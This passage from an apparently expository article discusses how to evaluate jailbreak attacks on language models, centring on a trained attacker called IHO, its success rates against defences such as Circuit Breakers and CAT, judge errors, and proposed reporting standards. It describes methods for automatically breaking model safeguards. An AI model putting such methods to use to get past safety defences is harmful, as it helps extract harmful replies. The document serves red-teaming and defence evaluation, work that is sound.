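They advise separating two kinds of research. A paper that exposes a real danger can be valuable even if it leaves "harm" vague. A paper that aims at scientific understanding should study a narrow, formal problem, and one possibility they mention is jailbreaks limited to a prefix of fixed length. Such a limit would give every attack the same set of permitted prompts, which text classifiers have never had, but it would not improve the judge that decides whether an attack succeeded.

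### A candidate from Munich

A group at the Technical University of Munich takes a more hopeful view. In June 2026 it published *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026), which credits AutoAttack with largely solving the evaluation problem for image classifiers, observes that jailbreak research has no equivalent, and proposes one. The group lists six criteria for a good attack:

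- **Knowledge and access:** it should need only the model's replies, because most commercial models keep their weights secret.
- **Transferability:** an attack developed on some requests or models should work on others.
- **Adaptability:** it should adjust itself to the defended system using that system's replies.
- **Applicability:** it should need little manual work, little engineering and few queries to the target.
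- **Efficiency:** the whole process, including any training and judging, should be cheap.
- **Harmfulness:** it should get seriously harmful replies, and more computation should make it stronger.

The group's attack, Indirect Harmfulness Optimization (IHO), trains a language model to write prompts, using a judge's scores for the target's replies as feedback. The group calls IHO "adapting" rather than "adaptive" because it learns from the defended system without anyone studying how the defence works.

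They split JailbreakBench's 100 requests into 60 for training and 40 for testing. To make the comparison fair, they gave every attack 512 replies from the target per request, except in one run of an attack called PAIR, which used its usual, smaller budget. The table gives success rates on the 40 test requests, in percent, as judged by StrongREJECT with a threshold of 0.8. The first two targets are undefended, and the PAIR results are for the full budget. PAIR uses a language model to rewrite prompts, Jailbreak-R1 is another trained attacker, and Inpainting is the untrained method that IHO builds on.

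| Target | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Jailbreak-R1 | Inpainting | IHO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82 | 85 | 60 | 88 | 68 | 97 |
| Llama-3-8B | 60 | 40 | 72 | 68 | 50 | 80 |
| Circuit Breakers | 0 | 12 | 12 | 17 | 25 | 72 |
| Circuit Breakers with a detector | Can't run | 0 | 7 | 10 | 20 | 57 |
| Latent adversarial training | 10 | 12 | 0 | 38 | 23 | 45 |
| CAT | 0 | 17 | 0 | 45 | 23 | 53 |

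IHO has the highest success rate in every row, and its lead is largest on the two systems with Circuit Breakers. However, its designers chose the comparison, tuned IHO extensively and ran most of the other attacks with default settings. The budgets aren't quite equal either, because IHO also collects replies from the target during training. Its listed settings appear to be 15,360 samples in each of six training cycles, or about 1,500 for each training request, on top of the 512. IHO was tested on new requests, but against the same targets it had trained on.

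The choice of judge also affects the comparison. When the designers replaced StrongREJECT, which was used to train IHO, with HarmBench's judge, IHO's lead over Inpainting on Circuit Breakers fell from 47 points to 10, and from 37 to 5 with the detector added. The lead hardly changed on the other two defences. IHO may have learned to exploit StrongREJECT on Circuit Breakers, or HarmBench's judge may score Inpainting too highly there, since models with this defence often answer harmful requests with gibberish that some judges misclassify.

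Human labels can help settle such questions. For Inpainting on Circuit Breakers, StrongREJECT gave a success rate of 36.7% and human labels gave 11.7%, so the automatic figure was 213% too high. This overstatement, for one combination of attack and defence, was the largest in the study. One of the paper's authors did all the labelling, without knowing which attack or defence had produced each reply. After a similar correction, IHO still did clearly better than Inpainting.

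The designers also wanted to test commercial models and had a research grant for this kind of work, but OpenAI suspended their account during preliminary experiments. They attacked GLM-5.3-Flash through its public interface instead, with 128 attempts per request. As scored by StrongREJECT, IHO succeeded on 85.0% of requests and Jailbreak-R1 on 22.5%. A version of IHO trained on a different, less robust model succeeded on 92.5%. The designers suspect that IHO had more successes to learn from when it trained on the weaker model.

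If they are right, a defence could weaken IHO by giving it too little feedback, even if many successful prompts exist, just as gradient masking weakens PGD. IHO would then need its own list of warning signs, like the one Athalye and colleagues made for image attacks. One sign could be that training IHO on the defended model produces a weaker attack than transferring one trained on another model.

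### What would a standard attack gain, and what would it risk?

Researchers testing a jailbreak defence can choose weak attacks, give them few attempts and pick a lenient threshold without breaking any agreed rule. A standard attack would make their results easier to compare and set a minimum for them to meet. An automated attack that learns from the defended system would probably have exposed weaknesses in many of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues later broke, before those defences were published.

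A standard attack would also save work, since few groups can run tests as large as those by Nasr and colleagues. A shared program also lets researchers correct errors once for everybody. While building IHO, its designers found and reported a bug in the published code for Inpainting, and the original authors fixed it.

But choosing a standard early could have gone badly. In 2024, Mazeika and colleagues considered GCG the most effective attack on robust models such as Llama 2. If the field had made it the standard then, Circuit Breakers and CAT would now have perfect scores, because GCG succeeded on none of the 40 test requests against either. IHO succeeded on more than half of the requests against each, so a developer who relied on GCG would have released a vulnerable model.

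Developers can also fit a defence to a standard attack, on purpose or not, as Mazeika and colleagues did when they trained R2D2 on GCG. A standard that trains a new attacker against each defence is harder to memorise than a fixed list of prompts, but a defence could still learn to resist the style of prompt that such attackers tend to write.

AutoAttack has remained useful since 2020, largely because the limits on how an attacker may alter a picture have stayed the same. Jailbreaks have no fixed limits, so people can keep inventing kinds of prompt that an older attack doesn't cover. A standard attack for language models would therefore need regular replacement, and new results couldn't be compared with earlier ones unless somebody retested the old defences with the new attack.

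A standard attack seems worth having as an entry requirement. It would rule out any defence that fails it without further testing, provided that people have confirmed that some of the replies are harmful. Defences that pass would still need to be tested with attacks designed against them. The risk is that people will treat a pass as proof of safety, or rank defences by small differences in their scores. IHO is a reasonable candidate for this role, but outsiders should first run it on defences that its designers didn't choose.

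### Agreeing on everything except the attack

Researchers could make results far more comparable without choosing a standard attack. The simplest first step is to agree on threat models. For jailbreaks, one threat model could let the attacker send any prompt but see only the replies, and another could give the attacker the model's weights. Papers that let the attacker retrain the model would need a separate comparison. For prompt injections, the threat model would state which documents the attacker controls and which actions count as unauthorised.

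A shared budget should include every reply that an attack collects from the target, including those it uses for training. It should also cover computation, because GCG can spend hours on gradients before it asks for a single reply. Researchers don't have to agree on one number of attempts. If an attack collects $m$ replies to a request and $k$ of them are harmful, the chance of finding at least one harmful reply among $n$ randomly chosen ones is

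$$1 - \binom{m-k}{n} \Big/ \binom{m}{n}.$$

If 4 of 512 replies are harmful, the formula gives a success rate of 0.8% for one attempt and 68% for 128 attempts. One experiment can therefore show the success rate for any smaller number of attempts, and the IHO paper uses the formula this way.

The judge should be a fixed model that anyone can download. Mazeika and colleagues warn that companies can change a closed judge without notice or withdraw it. Neither the attack nor the defence should use the same judge during development. Since every known judge makes mistakes, people should also label a sample of the flagged replies for each combination of attack and defence. If a share $p$ of the flagged replies proves harmful, a request with $K$ flagged replies has an estimated probability of

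$$1 - (1 - p)^K$$

of including at least one real success. With $p$ at 22%, as in the audit by Schwinn and colleagues, one flagged reply gives 22% and ten give 92%. This is why they recommend collecting several flagged replies per request instead of stopping at the first. But the formula assumes independent errors, and ten similar replies may all fool the judge for the same reason. In that case 92% is far too high, and someone has to read the replies.

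The reporting rule matters most when a paper combines several attacks. A per-example worst case counts the defence as broken on an example if any attack is judged to succeed, so each additional attack adds false alarms as well as real successes. Researchers should therefore check the reported successes by hand where they can, and report how often the defended model refuses harmless requests.

They should also show results at more than one threshold. Lowering StrongREJECT's threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 raises IHO's success rate to 100% on all four defended systems in the table. A single threshold can also reverse a comparison between attacks. At 0.5, an attack whose four replies all score 0.49 fails, while one that scores 0.51 once and zero three times succeeds. IHO's designers suggest averaging over all thresholds and numbers of attempts, which gives the first attack 0.49 and the second about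 0.32.
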